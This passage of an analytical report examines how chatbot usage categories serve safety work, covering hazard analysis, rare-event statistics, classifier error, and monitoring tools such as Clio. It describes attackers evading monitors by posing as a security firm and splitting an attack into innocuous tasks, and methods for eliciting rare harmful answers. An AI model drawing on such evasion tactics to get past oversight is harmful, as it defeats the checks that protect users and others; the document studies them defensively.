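Chatterji and colleagues report agreement only for the broad topics, so the test doesn't show how well the model recognises health questions. A sample of 149 messages would also be too small to measure this. If health, fitness, beauty and self-care made up 5.7 per cent of the sample, as in OpenAI's 2025 study, it would contain about eight such messages.

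The satisfaction label is nearly useless for assessing safety. It relies on the user's next message, and the labelers never saw ChatGPT's reply. When users had given a thumbs-down, the classifier was about as likely to label their next message a sign of a good exchange as of a bad one. Even a perfectly accurate label would measure only whether the user was satisfied, so it would count an exchange as good if the user was pleased with an answer that gave the wrong dose.

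When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella checked their labels on 194 donated conversations, Anthropic's prompt for separating work, coursework and personal use did well, with a kappa of 0.82. The most common error was labeling personal conversations as work. The prompt for Asking, Doing and Expressing reached only 0.55, but Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had changed the definition of Expressing, so this isn't an exact repeat of OpenAI's test.

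The reported F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.84 for Asking and 0.77 for Doing. The score for Expressing works out at about 0.48 from the reported figures, because the classifier often applied that label when people mentioned something personal while asking for help. One user, for example, listed symptoms before asking what a newly prescribed medicine does. Such messages matter for safety because the personal details determine which answer is safe.

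### One conversation under every scheme

Suppose a woman is looking after her 84-year-old father. At two in the morning she tells a chatbot that he took a sedative at ten and is still awake, and asks how much more he can safely have. The model answers. She then has it draft a message to the pharmacy, which is closed, asking whether his dose should change. Going by the published definitions, the schemes would probably label the conversation like this:

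| Scheme | Dose question | Message to the pharmacy | Danger still visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| O*NET tasks | A pharmacist's or nurse's task, for the whole conversation | Same label | Partly, but it looks like a professional's work |
| O*NET work activities | Research healthcare issues | A writing activity | Health, in the first message only |
| OpenAI's 24 topics | Health, fitness, beauty or self-care | Personal writing or communication | Health, in the first message only |
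| OpenAI's published topics | Practical guidance | Writing | No |
| Asking, Doing or Expressing | Asking | Doing | No |
| Anthropic's primitives | Personal use, probably successful | Same label | No |
| Anthropic's output types | Guidance or a written message, for the whole conversation | Same label | No |
| Clio | A cluster such as "advise on medicines for relatives" | Same cluster | Mostly, if the cluster is large enough |
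| AI Observatory | Topic: health and relationships | Same topic, continuing an earlier task | Health, in both messages |

Even the detailed health label is very broad. One of the examples in OpenAI's prompt is a question about how to do one's eyebrows.

OpenAI's classifier labels the pharmacy message by the kind of help the user wants in the last message, so the draft gets the same label as a birthday card, with no sign that it concerns medicine. The draft can also be dangerous in itself, because if the model writes that the father took one tablet when he took two, the pharmacist may give advice based on a false record. OpenAI's 2025 study sampled one message from each conversation, so it had an even chance of picking this one and never counting the dose question.

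Clio keeps the most detail because its summary can mention an elderly parent, a sedative and a question about a further dose. But the summary would probably omit the drug's brand name because it is a proper noun, even though the safe dose depends on the drug. If few people ask similar questions, the conversation may also end up in a cluster about sleep.

### How a hazard analysis would treat the conversation

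To judge the danger, a safety engineer needs to know who could be harmed and how badly. In this case, too much sedative could kill the father, who isn't the user and may not know that anyone has asked a chatbot. The engineer also needs to know how far the daughter relies on the answer. She can't reach the pharmacy and may act within minutes, and she can't easily reverse the effect of a tablet once he has swallowed it. His age makes him vulnerable, and her exhaustion makes her more likely to misread the reply. The model's tools also matter, because a model that can order medicines could cause harm that a text-only model could not.

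System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such dangers. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed it on the principle that accidents result from inadequate control, which can happen even when no part has broken. Khlaaf considers such methods necessary because techniques designed for hardware are meant to find random component failures and miss dangers that arise from how a system's parts interact.

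STPA has four steps. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, such as a patient's death, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as a patient receiving too much sedative. They then draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what influences whom. In this case the model advises the daughter, who gives her father the tablets. Information flows back the other way, but the model receives only what the daughter types about her father.

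In the third step, the analysts take each action in the diagram and look for four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the model's advice on the dose, they might find these:

| Way of being unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The model doesn't give needed advice | It doesn't tell her to call an ambulance when she says he is hard to wake |
| It gives unsafe advice | It names a dose suitable for a healthy younger adult |
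| It gives advice at the wrong time or in the wrong order | It names a dose before asking what he has already taken |
| It stops too soon or continues too long | It keeps supporting nightly use for weeks |

In the last step, analysts look for causes. The model may have no information about the father's kidney disease, or the daughter may confuse milligrams with tablets. The analysts use these causes to write requirements, such as that the model must ask about earlier doses before it discusses another one.

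Usage categories are most useful in the third step, because the same advice can be safe for one person and deadly for another. Analysts need a realistic list of circumstances, and in real conversations they can find some that they would never have imagined. Categories can also help with the control structure if they include which tools the model can use. When the model can send the pharmacy message itself, for instance, the daughter may no longer read it first.

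STPA doesn't require probabilities, so a single conversation can be enough to add a new circumstance to the analysis. Even a use whose share is too small to measure can therefore be useful, provided that a category or description keeps its details. An entry such as "Practical guidance, 28.1 per cent" doesn't describe any circumstance that analysts could add.

### What the existing labels leave out

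The published schemes cover very little of what the analysts need:

| Information needed | Closest existing label |
|---|---|
| Who could be harmed | A Clio summary, if it mentions the father |
| How badly | None for chat, though a health topic is a rough hint |
| How far the user relies on the answer | None |
| Whether the result can be undone | None for chat; Anthropic rated this for tool calls |
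| What tools the model has | None for chat; studies of agents count some tools |
| How vulnerable the people are | A Clio summary, or the ratings of vulnerable users by Sharma and colleagues |

Sharma and colleagues' ratings apply to users, so they might miss a vulnerable father if the user is his calm, healthy daughter. *Bowling with ChatGPT* comes a little closer to catching such cases because it labels each user message for personal data. Such a label could help find conversations that contain medical details, but a healthy person's blood pressure and a dying person's would both count as health data.

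### The case for keeping economic categories

Nobody designed these schemes for safety, which is the obvious defence of them. OpenAI describes the aim of Signals as "a consistent, aggregated view" of ChatGPT's place in the economy and everyday life. Consistency is valuable because changing the categories would make it hard to compare one year with the next. Outsiders benefit too, and even Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, who criticise OpenAI's topics, used them to compare their four countries with the company's figures.

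This is a good reason to keep the old labels, but it doesn't justify leaving out new ones. A developer can add a separate severity label to the same messages and keep publishing the old series unchanged.

The additional cost in privacy would be small. Under the settings of Signals version 1.0, the noise is proportional to the square root of the number of tables that one message can affect, which is 21. A new table that crosses topic with severity would make it 22, and

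√(22/21) = 1.024,

so every count would need only 2.4 per cent more noise. Six new tables would raise the noise by about 13 per cent, which would still leave it below ordinary sampling error in all but the smallest categories.

Accuracy is a bigger problem than noise. If trained readers can't agree on how severe a mistake would be, a precise-looking table of severity would be worse than no table. OpenAI should measure how well nurses or pharmacists agree on severity in a few hundred public conversations before it labels ChatGPT conversations this way.

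### Proposals to add risk attributes

Anthropic has already labelled something close to severity. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) used Clio to sort 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from 25 April to 9 May 2026 into five groups by "task criticality" and six by how users engaged with Claude's output. Combining the two classifications could show how often people accept an answer without question when a lot depends on it, which would be a first measure of reliance. But a task can be critical without being dangerous. A job application may be critical to the applicant, but a poor one won't injure anybody. The sample also excludes Claude Code and Cowork, where the model is more likely to have tools that can do damage.

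*Safety Nudges* (2026) cross-tabulated OpenAI's topics with warnings from a tool that alerts users to risks as they chat. Conversations about physical health made up less than 6 per cent of the sample, but the tool flagged 68.8 per cent of their turns, nearly always for reliance on AI in health or legal matters. It flagged 57.8 per cent of turns in conversations about financial advice and only 30 per cent in those about legal advice. Topic predicted the kind of risk better than it predicted the rate of flags. Testers can therefore use topics to decide which failures to look for, but shouldn't assume that all serious subjects are equally risky.

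A flag in that study doesn't mean the answer was wrong or that anyone was harmed. The researchers assigned each conversation one main purpose, so if they had classed the daughter's conversation as writing, a flag on her dose question would have counted towards writing.

*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) proposes looking for risk factors for psychological harm only in the model's replies. This limits the use of private messages and focuses on behaviour the developer can change. The same approach would work less well for advice about medicines. A reply that recommends one more tablet may look harmless if only the user's message mentions that the patient is 84 and has already taken one.

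The paper suggests testing detectors on synthetic and public conversations, which would avoid routine reading of users' chats. It also warns that a detector's probabilities may become inaccurate when the traffic changes. A detector tested this way could help a developer find dangerous replies, but its raw count would be a poor estimate of how common they are, especially when they are rare, because false alarms can then outnumber real cases.

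The developer could record exactly which tools the model had without a classifier, because its own software determines them. Severity and vulnerability have to be judged, but the conversation often contains enough clues to do so. Reliance is the hardest to assess, because the log would look the same whether the daughter phoned a doctor after the chat or went straight to the medicine cabinet. The developer could send a short follow-up survey to users who had agreed to it, asking what they did next.

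### Harm taxonomies and their missing frequencies

Lists of the harms that AI can cause have the opposite weakness, since they name dangers without showing how often the circumstances that lead to them arise. Khlaaf makes this criticism of *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger and colleagues, 2021), and adds that such a list doesn't show how each harm applies to a particular system or how to look for it.

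Khlaaf instead proposes a table with a row for each hazard and columns for its circumstances. The sedative case would go under "Human Health", with the daughter as the end user and age and health status as relevant characteristics. The father is harder to place because Khlaaf's list focuses on people who use, build or supply data for the system, though "model subject" might fit him. The possible effect is death, so the severity is "catastrophic", or category 1.

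To complete the entry, the analyst needs a letter for frequency, from A for "frequent" to E for "improbable". The severity is clear, but the case could be anything from 1A to 1E, and OpenAI's published topics are too broad to narrow this down. A count of questions about sedatives for elderly people would at least measure the exposure. To make such counts possible, developers could start from a list of hazards and create a usage category for each one, with a definition that specifies the circumstances that make it dangerous.

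## What a usage sample can say about rare, high-consequence uses

Even if a study had a category for every hazard, many of the counts would be zero. Suppose OpenAI searched a random sample of a million ChatGPT messages for requests for help making a nerve agent and found none. ChatGPT handles so many messages that it could still receive thousands of these requests a day. A count of zero puts an upper limit on how common a use can be, but only if the classifier recognises every case in the sample.

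### No cases in a million messages

Let p be the true share of messages that belong to the category, and n the number of messages in the sample. If researchers draw the messages independently, the chance that they find no case is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the share at which this chance has fallen to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For a small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

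p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a million messages, the limit is 3 in a million. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume, that still allows

2.5 billion × 3/1,000,000 = 7,500 messages a day.

To bring the limit down to one message a day, OpenAI would have to check 7.5 billion messages, or three days of traffic, and find nothing.

| True share | Messages a day | Expected in a sample of a million | Chance of finding none |
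|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 250,000 | 100 | practically zero |
| 1 in 100,000 | 25,000 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1 in 1 million | 2,500 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 10 million | 250 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 2.5 | 0.001 | 99.9% |

A million messages are therefore plenty for uses that are merely uncommon, but too few for those in the last two rows. Signs of psychosis or mania, which OpenAI estimated at 0.01 per cent of messages, belong in the first row.

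Drug safety researchers use the same rule when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes it as a regulatory requirement. *SignalCount* (2026) presents a system for counting text records that match a description. When its sample contains no match, the system uses a 90 per cent version of the rule, 2.3/n, to calculate an upper limit, which an interface can show as "fewer than" some number. A usage study could also report an upper limit instead of zero.

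The limit of 3/n applies to one category, chosen in advance. Someone who checks 1,000 categories this way should expect some of the limits to be wrong by chance. To be 95 per cent sure that all 1,000 limits hold, they would need to raise each to ln(1,000/0.05)/n, which is about 10 in a million when n is one million.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI had an unreleased model write the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations, and used the results to predict how often it would misbehave after release. They then audited about 700,000 items of real traffic for new kinds of misbehaviour. The rule of three would limit the rate of any kind they missed to about 4 in a million. But they assumed the audit would notice a new kind only if it occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds, which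 raised the limit to 29 in a million. At 2.5 billion replies a day, a kind of misbehaviour just below that limit would occur about 70,000 times a day.

### Misses and false alarms

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked before believing a report of zero events. In a usage study, that depends on the share of real cases the classifier catches. If it catches only a fraction b of them, the upper limit on the rate rises from 3/n to 3/(bn).

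Anthropic found large differences in b when it used Clio to check its safety classifiers. The classifiers had flagged 60 per cent of conversations in a cluster about writing novels with extreme sexual and violent content, but only 31 per cent in a cluster about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. If every conversation in the second cluster deserved a flag, b was 0.31 there, and the limit from a million messages without a flag would be about 10 in a million instead of 3.

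False alarms cause a different problem. Suppose that a use makes up one message in 100,000, and that the classifier catches every case but also flags one in 1,000 harmless messages. A sample of a million would give:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 10 | 0 |
| Harmless messages | 1,000 | 998,990 |

Only 10 of the 1,010 flagged messages, or about 1 per cent, are actual instances of the use. A study that published the share of messages flagged would overstate how common the use is about a hundredfold.

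A false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 is hard to achieve. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to judge whether a chatbot had failed its user in conversations from WildChat. With the best of three procedures, the two models disagreed on 6 per cent of conversations. At least one model must be wrong whenever they disagree, so the worse of the two was wrong at least 3 per cent of the time. A classifier should be better at identifying conversations about nerve agents, since failure is a much vaguer idea, but its error rate would have to be 30 times lower to reach one in 1,000.

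Epidemiologists have a standard correction for imperfect tests, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Let a be the false-positive rate. Among N messages, the expected number of flags is N[a + (b − a)p], a relationship that *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* uses to decide how many positive tests are compatible with the near-disappearance of a parasite. If f is the flagged share, solving for p gives

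p = (f − a)/(b − a).

In the example, f is 0.00101, a is 0.001 and b is 1, so the formula correctly gives one in 100,000. But it would be useless here in practice, because the number of flags varies by about √1,010, or 32, from one sample to the next, three times the number of real cases. In nearly four samples out of ten, the classifier would flag fewer than 1,000 messages and the formula would give a negative share.

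The formula also requires an extremely accurate value for a. If the true false-positive rate were 1.1 in 1,000 and the researchers assumed 1 in 1,000, they would estimate 110 real cases instead of 10. Just to reduce the uncertainty in a to the size of the share they want to measure, they would have to check the classifier on about 10 million harmless messages. If a equals b, the classifier flags real and harmless messages equally often, and the formula divides by zero.

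False alarms also raise the upper limit. Suppose nobody in a sample of a million messages asks about nerve agents, and the classifier flags the expected 1,000 harmless messages. Even if the researchers know the false-alarm rate exactly, 1,000 flags are compatible with up to 52 real cases, so the upper limit is 52 in a million.

The easiest remedy is to have people read all the flagged messages, which takes a few days in this example. This removes false alarms but doesn't find the real cases the classifier missed. If it missed four of the ten, reviewers would have to read about 250,000 unflagged messages to find one.

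### Linked messages and hidden purposes

The rule of three assumes independent draws. A simple random sample of one month's messages meets this condition for that month, even if a few users send most of the messages. The condition fails when a study takes many conversations from each person, as donated panels do, because a person's conversations resemble each other. The effective sample size is then

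n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where m is the number of conversations per person and ρ measures how alike one person's conversations are, from 0 (no more than anyone else's) to 1 (identical).

Rutgers' panel has 3.4 million conversations from 65,689 adults, or about 52 each. With ρ at 0.1, they give about as much information as 560,000 independent conversations. For a dangerous use that a handful of people pursue in nearly all their conversations, ρ is close to 1 and the effective sample size is about the number of people. If the panel contained no case of such a use, the upper limit on its rate would be 46 in a million, rather than the 0.9 in a million calculated from the number of conversations. The formula also assumes that everyone contributes the same number of conversations. When some people contribute far more than others, the effective sample is usually smaller.

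Coordinated campaigns make even a count of accounts misleading, because one person may control thousands of them. Campaigns also come and go, so twelve monthly samples without one may contain 12 million messages but provide only 12 observations for predicting whether a campaign will start next month. If campaigns start independently from month to month, those samples are still consistent, at the upper 95 per cent confidence limit, with a campaign starting in 22 per cent of months.

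A lone user is even less likely to appear in a sample. If people send 75 billion messages a month, a sample of one million includes one message in 75,000. Someone who sends 200 messages while planning a poisoning has about a 1 in 375 chance of having any of them sampled, and a sampled message may be a request like "make it shorter" that doesn't reveal the plan.

Random sampling fails when people hide their purpose. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had told Claude they worked for a cybersecurity firm, and had split their attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. A reader who drew one of those messages would probably have counted it as ordinary security work. In such cases b is close to zero, and the limit of 3/(bn) is so high that it excludes almost nothing. A larger sample only adds more messages that the reader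 misjudges.

### Uses that nobody has seen yet

Researchers can also estimate how much traffic belongs to categories that have not yet appeared. The method, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, counts the categories that appear exactly once. If N₁ is that number and n is the sample size, the Good-Turing estimate is

probability that the next message belongs to an unseen category ≈ N₁/n.

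Suppose a sample of 20 messages contains eight about recipes, six about coding, three about job applications, and one each about a dream, a tax form and a dog bite. Three categories appear only once, so the estimated chance that the next message belongs to a category not yet in the sample is 3/20, or 15 per cent. The estimate comes from removing one message at random and treating it as the next message, with the other 19 as the sample. The removed message's category is missing from the other 19 only if the message is about the dream, the tax form or the dog bite, which happens three times in 20.

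The estimate depends on how finely the researchers divide the categories. With OpenAI's seven published topics, N₁ is zero and nothing seems to be missing. If every request counted as its own category, the estimate would be close to 100 per cent. Misclassified messages can also raise the estimate by creating categories with a single member. Outsiders can't calculate the estimate from Clio's published clusters, because its privacy rules remove small clusters.

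Good-Turing estimates the total share of unseen uses, but not how many there are or what they are. The missing 15 per cent could be crossword clues, questions about nerve agents, or both. Even a small estimate is not reassuring, because an unseen use that accounts for one message in a million could do more harm than all the requests for recipes.

A sample can, however, limit how large the largest unseen category could be, which is the subject of *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026). The shares add up to 1, so at most 1/p categories can have a share of p or more, and each has a chance of at most (1 − p)ⁿ of being absent from a sample of n messages. The chance that at least one of them is absent is therefore at most (1/p) × (1 − p)ⁿ. For a sample of a million messages, this limit is 5 per cent when p is about 14 in a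 million. If every message is sorted correctly, a sample of that size can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, an unseen use with more than about 35,000 messages a day, however many categories exist.

### Lessons from aircraft and cars

Safety engineers met the same limits decades ago when they tried to prove by testing that software almost never fails. The target for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To show this by testing one copy of the software, the rule of three requires 3 billion hours without failure, or about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini showed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that if the only evidence about a system is that it has worked for a given time, the odds that it will work for as long again are only about even. By this reasoning, a year of chatbot use without a catastrophe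 gives, on its own, about even odds of another year without one.

In Buhl and colleagues' example of a safety case, the goal is to keep the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people below one in ten million. Showing this by experience alone would take 30 million years without such an event.

Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about life-critical software in the same year, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also rejected a popular proposed solution, in which several teams write separate versions of a program and the system fails only if the versions fail together. Multiplying the versions' failure rates gives a small number, but that number is the system's failure rate only if the versions fail independently, and testing can't feasibly establish that either.

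Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, made the calculation for self-driving cars. Americans suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would need

3 / (1.09/100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years.

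ChatGPT receives 275 million messages in under three hours, so chatbots have a big advantage over cars in volume. But a fatal crash is unmistakable and somebody records it, whereas a chat log may end before anyone acts on the advice. Developers therefore don't know the outcome of most conversations. Their evidence also goes out of date quickly, because both the model and the mix of uses change within months.

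Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies similar reasoning to safety tests. Suppose a model gives no harmful answer to 520 test prompts, and we compare two possible harm rates, one half the other. If the higher rate is 1 in 100, the clean result is about 14 times as likely under the lower rate, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. If the higher rate is 1 in 1,000, the clean result is only 1.3 times as likely under the lower one. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result less than doubles the odds in favour of the lower rate if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

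Kaur's calculation also shows the value of a test that better separates safe models from unsafe ones. In one illustration, an attack succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones. One failed attack is then as informative as about 4,400 harmless answers to ordinary prompts when the harm rate is 1 in 1,000. These success rates are invented, but the example gives a good reason to use skilled attackers rather than ever larger sets of random prompts.

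### Searching instead of sampling

Developers can improve their chances of finding rare, high-consequence uses through stratified sampling. They divide messages into groups, sample the suspicious group more heavily, and weight the results to reflect each group's true size. Williams and colleagues propose this method for failures as rare as one in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss.

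Suppose again that a use makes up one message in 100,000, or 25,000 a day. Suppose also that a filter that takes little compute flags 80 per cent of these messages and one in 1,000 harmless ones. It would flag about 2.5 million messages a day, of which 20,000 would be real cases. Reviewers who read 10,000 of the flagged messages would find about 79 real cases, enough to estimate the 20,000 reasonably well. If they read 10,000 messages from all traffic instead, they would probably find none.

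The other 5,000 cases are spread over nearly 2.5 billion unflagged messages. If the reviewers read 10,000 of those messages and found no cases, the upper bound from the rule of three would still be 750,000 cases a day. Stratified sampling therefore gives a good lower bound on how common a rare use is, but a very loose upper bound.

Scanning all traffic removes sampling error but not the classifier's mistakes. A false-positive rate of one in 1,000 would produce 2.5 million false alarms a day, and if a reviewer could check 500 a day, OpenAI would need 5,000 reviewers. A second classifier with the same error rate would reduce the false alarms to 2,500 if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Butler and Finelli's objection applies here, because the two classifiers may well make the same mistakes. Anthropic found that its classifiers' false alarms clustered in certain harmless subjects,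 such as security-related programming questions and job applications, which contain a lot of personal information.

Waiting for users to complain would miss most failures. Potts and Sudhof found that users gave a clear sign of a problem in only 12 per cent of the conversations that Claude judged to have failed. Users who wanted something dangerous and got it have even less reason to complain.

Clio can also reveal patterns across accounts. In the spam network mentioned earlier, many accounts asked Claude for search keywords on the same topic. No conversation broke the rules on its own, so even a perfect review of each one separately would have found no violations. Clio grouped them into one large cluster, which led staff to investigate the accounts. Anthropic also found accounts that used the same complex prompt for sexual role-play, and others that resold access to Claude. Clio caught several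 attempts that a search for identical wording would have missed.

Anthropic also uses Clio to look for particular risks. Before the 2024 US elections, it had Claude select conversations about American politics and voting, ran Clio on them, and had staff review the clusters. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules forbid. In October 2024, Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer. It then ran Clio on conversations in which Claude had done so, to look for dangers that its earlier tests might have missed.

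This method works best against large-scale abuse such as spam, which takes enough conversations to form a cluster. It is less likely to find a single poisoner, who doesn't need that many. Anthropic acknowledges that Clio can't prove a behaviour is absent, and its examples don't show what fraction of campaigns it catches. But the examples are convincing evidence that a search across accounts finds abuse that random samples can't.

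Developers publish some of the cases they catch in threat reports. The report on the Chinese hackers described an attack on about 30 organisations. Such a report proves that a use exists and can show how people disguise it, both of which a hazard analysis needs. It doesn't show what share of usage such cases make up, because it covers only those who were caught, and a rise in cases may just mean that the developer searched harder. Drug regulators treat voluntary reports of side effects with similar caution. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, they advise against using the rate of such reports to classify how common a side effect is.

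### Forecasts from test queries

Researchers can also estimate rare failures without waiting for them to happen. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) rely on the fact that a model may answer the same query differently each time. A model asked how to make chlorine gas might refuse 9,999 times and give useful instructions once. The researchers call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability.

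Most queries have a tiny elicitation probability, but the highest one in a set tends to rise predictably as the set grows. Let p be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the ten highest values in their test set,

log(1/n) = αψ + β, where ψ = −log(−log p),

and extend it to larger n. For example, if the worst of 100 queries succeeds once in 10⁴ tries and the worst of 1,000 once in 10³, the exponent has fallen by a quarter. The line predicts another fall of a quarter for each tenfold increase, to 10^2.25 (once in about 180 tries) for 10,000 queries and 10^1.69 (once in about 49) for 100,000.

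In tests on dangerous chemicals and biological substances, samples of at most 1,000 queries were used to make forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000 queries. These forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses were large. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

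Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on increases of up to a thousandfold in the number of queries. Going from 1,000 test queries to a day of ChatGPT traffic would be a 2.5-million-fold increase, and they had no way to check a forecast at that scale. They also assumed that real queries resemble the test queries and that attackers don't adapt when the model refuses.

Later methods need fewer trials to estimate very small probabilities. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling. It draws answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which often produces harmful ones, and weights each answer by how likely the ordinary model would be to give it. This works for fixed prompts, but searching for rare prompts this way is harder. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that for the rarest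 targets, such a search often finds nothing, so the estimate is zero.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare failure in stages. They keep the prompts with the worst replies, generate variations of them, and repeat. If one prompt in ten passes each of six stages, the probability of the final failure is one in a million. They used as few as 200 trials to estimate how often models write excessively long replies. But they generate their prompts from random numbers rather than from users' messages, and warn that their probabilities do not estimate how common the behaviour is in real use.

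These methods estimate how often a model fails on a given kind of prompt, but a developer still needs to know how often people send such prompts. *SCARCE* (2026) makes this explicit by examining how often a model would break its rules if a fraction η of its users were attackers. If η is one in 10,000 instead of one in a million, attackers cause 100 times as many violations. A developer could easily use a random sample of a million messages to distinguish these two rates if attackers openly stated their purpose, but not if they hid it.

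## Usage frequencies as estimates of exposure to harm

Multiplying how often people send a kind of prompt by how often the model fails on it gives an expected number of failures. For decades, car makers have used frequencies like these to decide how carefully to develop a part, and software testers have used them to decide where to spend their time.

### Exposure in road vehicles

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in cars. It defines exposure as being in a situation that would be hazardous if a particular failure happened at that moment. Driving fast in heavy traffic is such a situation if the accelerator might stick. Analysts rate every combination of failure and situation on three scales:

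| Scale | Lowest class | Highest class |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | S0: no injuries | S3: life-threatening or fatal injuries |
| Exposure | E0: "incredible" | E4: high probability |
| Controllability | C0: controllable in general | C3: difficult or impossible to control |

The three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A to D. Level D requires the most rigorous development. Hazards rated below A need only ordinary quality management.

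Unless one of the ratings is zero, the level depends only on the sum of the three class numbers. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, and 7 gives A, while a lower total requires only ordinary quality management. E4 means more than 10 per cent of driving time, E3 means 1 to 10 per cent, and E2 means less than 1 per cent. Because the exposure classes are roughly ten times apart, adding class numbers approximates multiplying frequencies.

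Analysts who applied the standard to hybrid cars rated a car speeding up by itself at 120 km/h in heavy traffic as S3 for severity, E4 for exposure and C3 for controllability, which gives level D. A loss of power above 130 km/h, in heavy traffic on a slippery road with poor visibility, is just as severe and hard to control. But drivers are in that situation only about 1 per cent of the time (E2), so the level is B.

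The three ratings don't include the chance of the failure itself. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* contrasts this with IEC 61508, a general industrial standard. One level of IEC 61508 requires the probability of a dangerous failure to be below one in 10 million per hour. ISO 26262 also gives each hazard the level of its worst situation instead of adding up the risk from different situations.

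Under that last rule, the exposure rating would depend on how finely usage was divided into categories. If health questions made up 5 per cent of a chatbot's messages, they would be rated E3. If they were divided equally among 100 medicines, each category would make up 0.05 per cent and be rated E2 at most, although nobody's risk had changed. ISO 26262 warns analysts against lists of situations so detailed that they lower the level inappropriately. Summing over all the categories would avoid this problem.

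Even for cars, accurately predicting exposure is one of the more difficult tasks in setting a hazard's level, according to *A Scenario-Based Approach to Assess Exposure for ASIL Determination* (2014). The analysts of the hybrid cars disagreed about the levels of two hazards because they lacked objective data on severity, exposure and controllability.

A low exposure rating can also make a deadly hazard look unimportant. Suppose a driver leaves adaptive cruise control on while taking a sharply curved motorway exit, and the radar misses the car in front. The severity is S3, but exposure to exit ramps is rated E2 and controllability C1, so the total is 6 and the hazard requires only ordinary quality management. When no valid statistics exist, the most cautious choice is to treat exposure as certain and rate the hazard by severity alone. DO-178C, the aviation industry's guidance on aircraft software,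 assigns its levels this way.

### Operational profiles in software testing

Musa's method puts more weight on frequencies than ISO 26262 does. In course slides, Musa (1999) gives part of the operational profile of a call-forwarding service. Answered voice calls to customers without a pager make up 18 per cent of operations, unanswered ones 17 per cent, and fax calls 15 per cent.

*An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering* (Musa and Williams, 2014) describes how engineers build such a profile. They identify everyone and everything that can start an operation, list the operations, and have experts review the list. They then count how often each operation occurs, preferably from system logs, and divide each count by the total to get a probability. If they have no data, they estimate the probabilities, and may give a group of rare operations equal ones. A typical system has between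 20 and several hundred operations. Each should differ from the others by more than 100 lines of code, so that testing it is likely to reveal faults that testing the others would not. A chatbot's categories have no such boundaries in the software, because the same model answers questions about recipes and sedatives.

Musa and Williams show the benefit with two operations, A and B, which account for 90 and 10 per cent of use. Each contains ten faults, and testers have ten hours, enough to fix ten faults. If they divide their time equally, five faults remain in each operation. Weighted by use, that is

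0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5 faults.

If they spend nine hours on A and one on B, the result is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8 faults.

In this example, testing in proportion to use is clearly better than an equal split, but spending all ten hours on A is best, because it leaves only 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1 weighted fault. The calculation assumes that all failures are equally bad. If a failure in B does more than nine times as much harm as one in A, testers should fix B first, even though people use it far less.

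Musa's method does allow for severity. Musa and Williams would have testers run every operation at least once, unless it is both very rare and non-critical. RIT's *SE 350 Software Process & Product Quality*, a university course, reproduces targets from Musa that become stricter as the damage grows:

| Damage from one failure | Tolerable failures per hour |
|---|---|
| $10 | 1 in 10 |
| $1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
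| 1–2 deaths, or about $1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Hundreds of deaths, or over $1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

In every row, the damage multiplied by the tolerable rate comes to about $1 an hour. The targets therefore limit expected harm, although Musa expresses them as failure rates.

### Calculating expected harm

For a chatbot, the expected harm per day is the sum over all uses of frequency, chance of failure and severity:

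H = N × Σ uᵢ fᵢ sᵢ.

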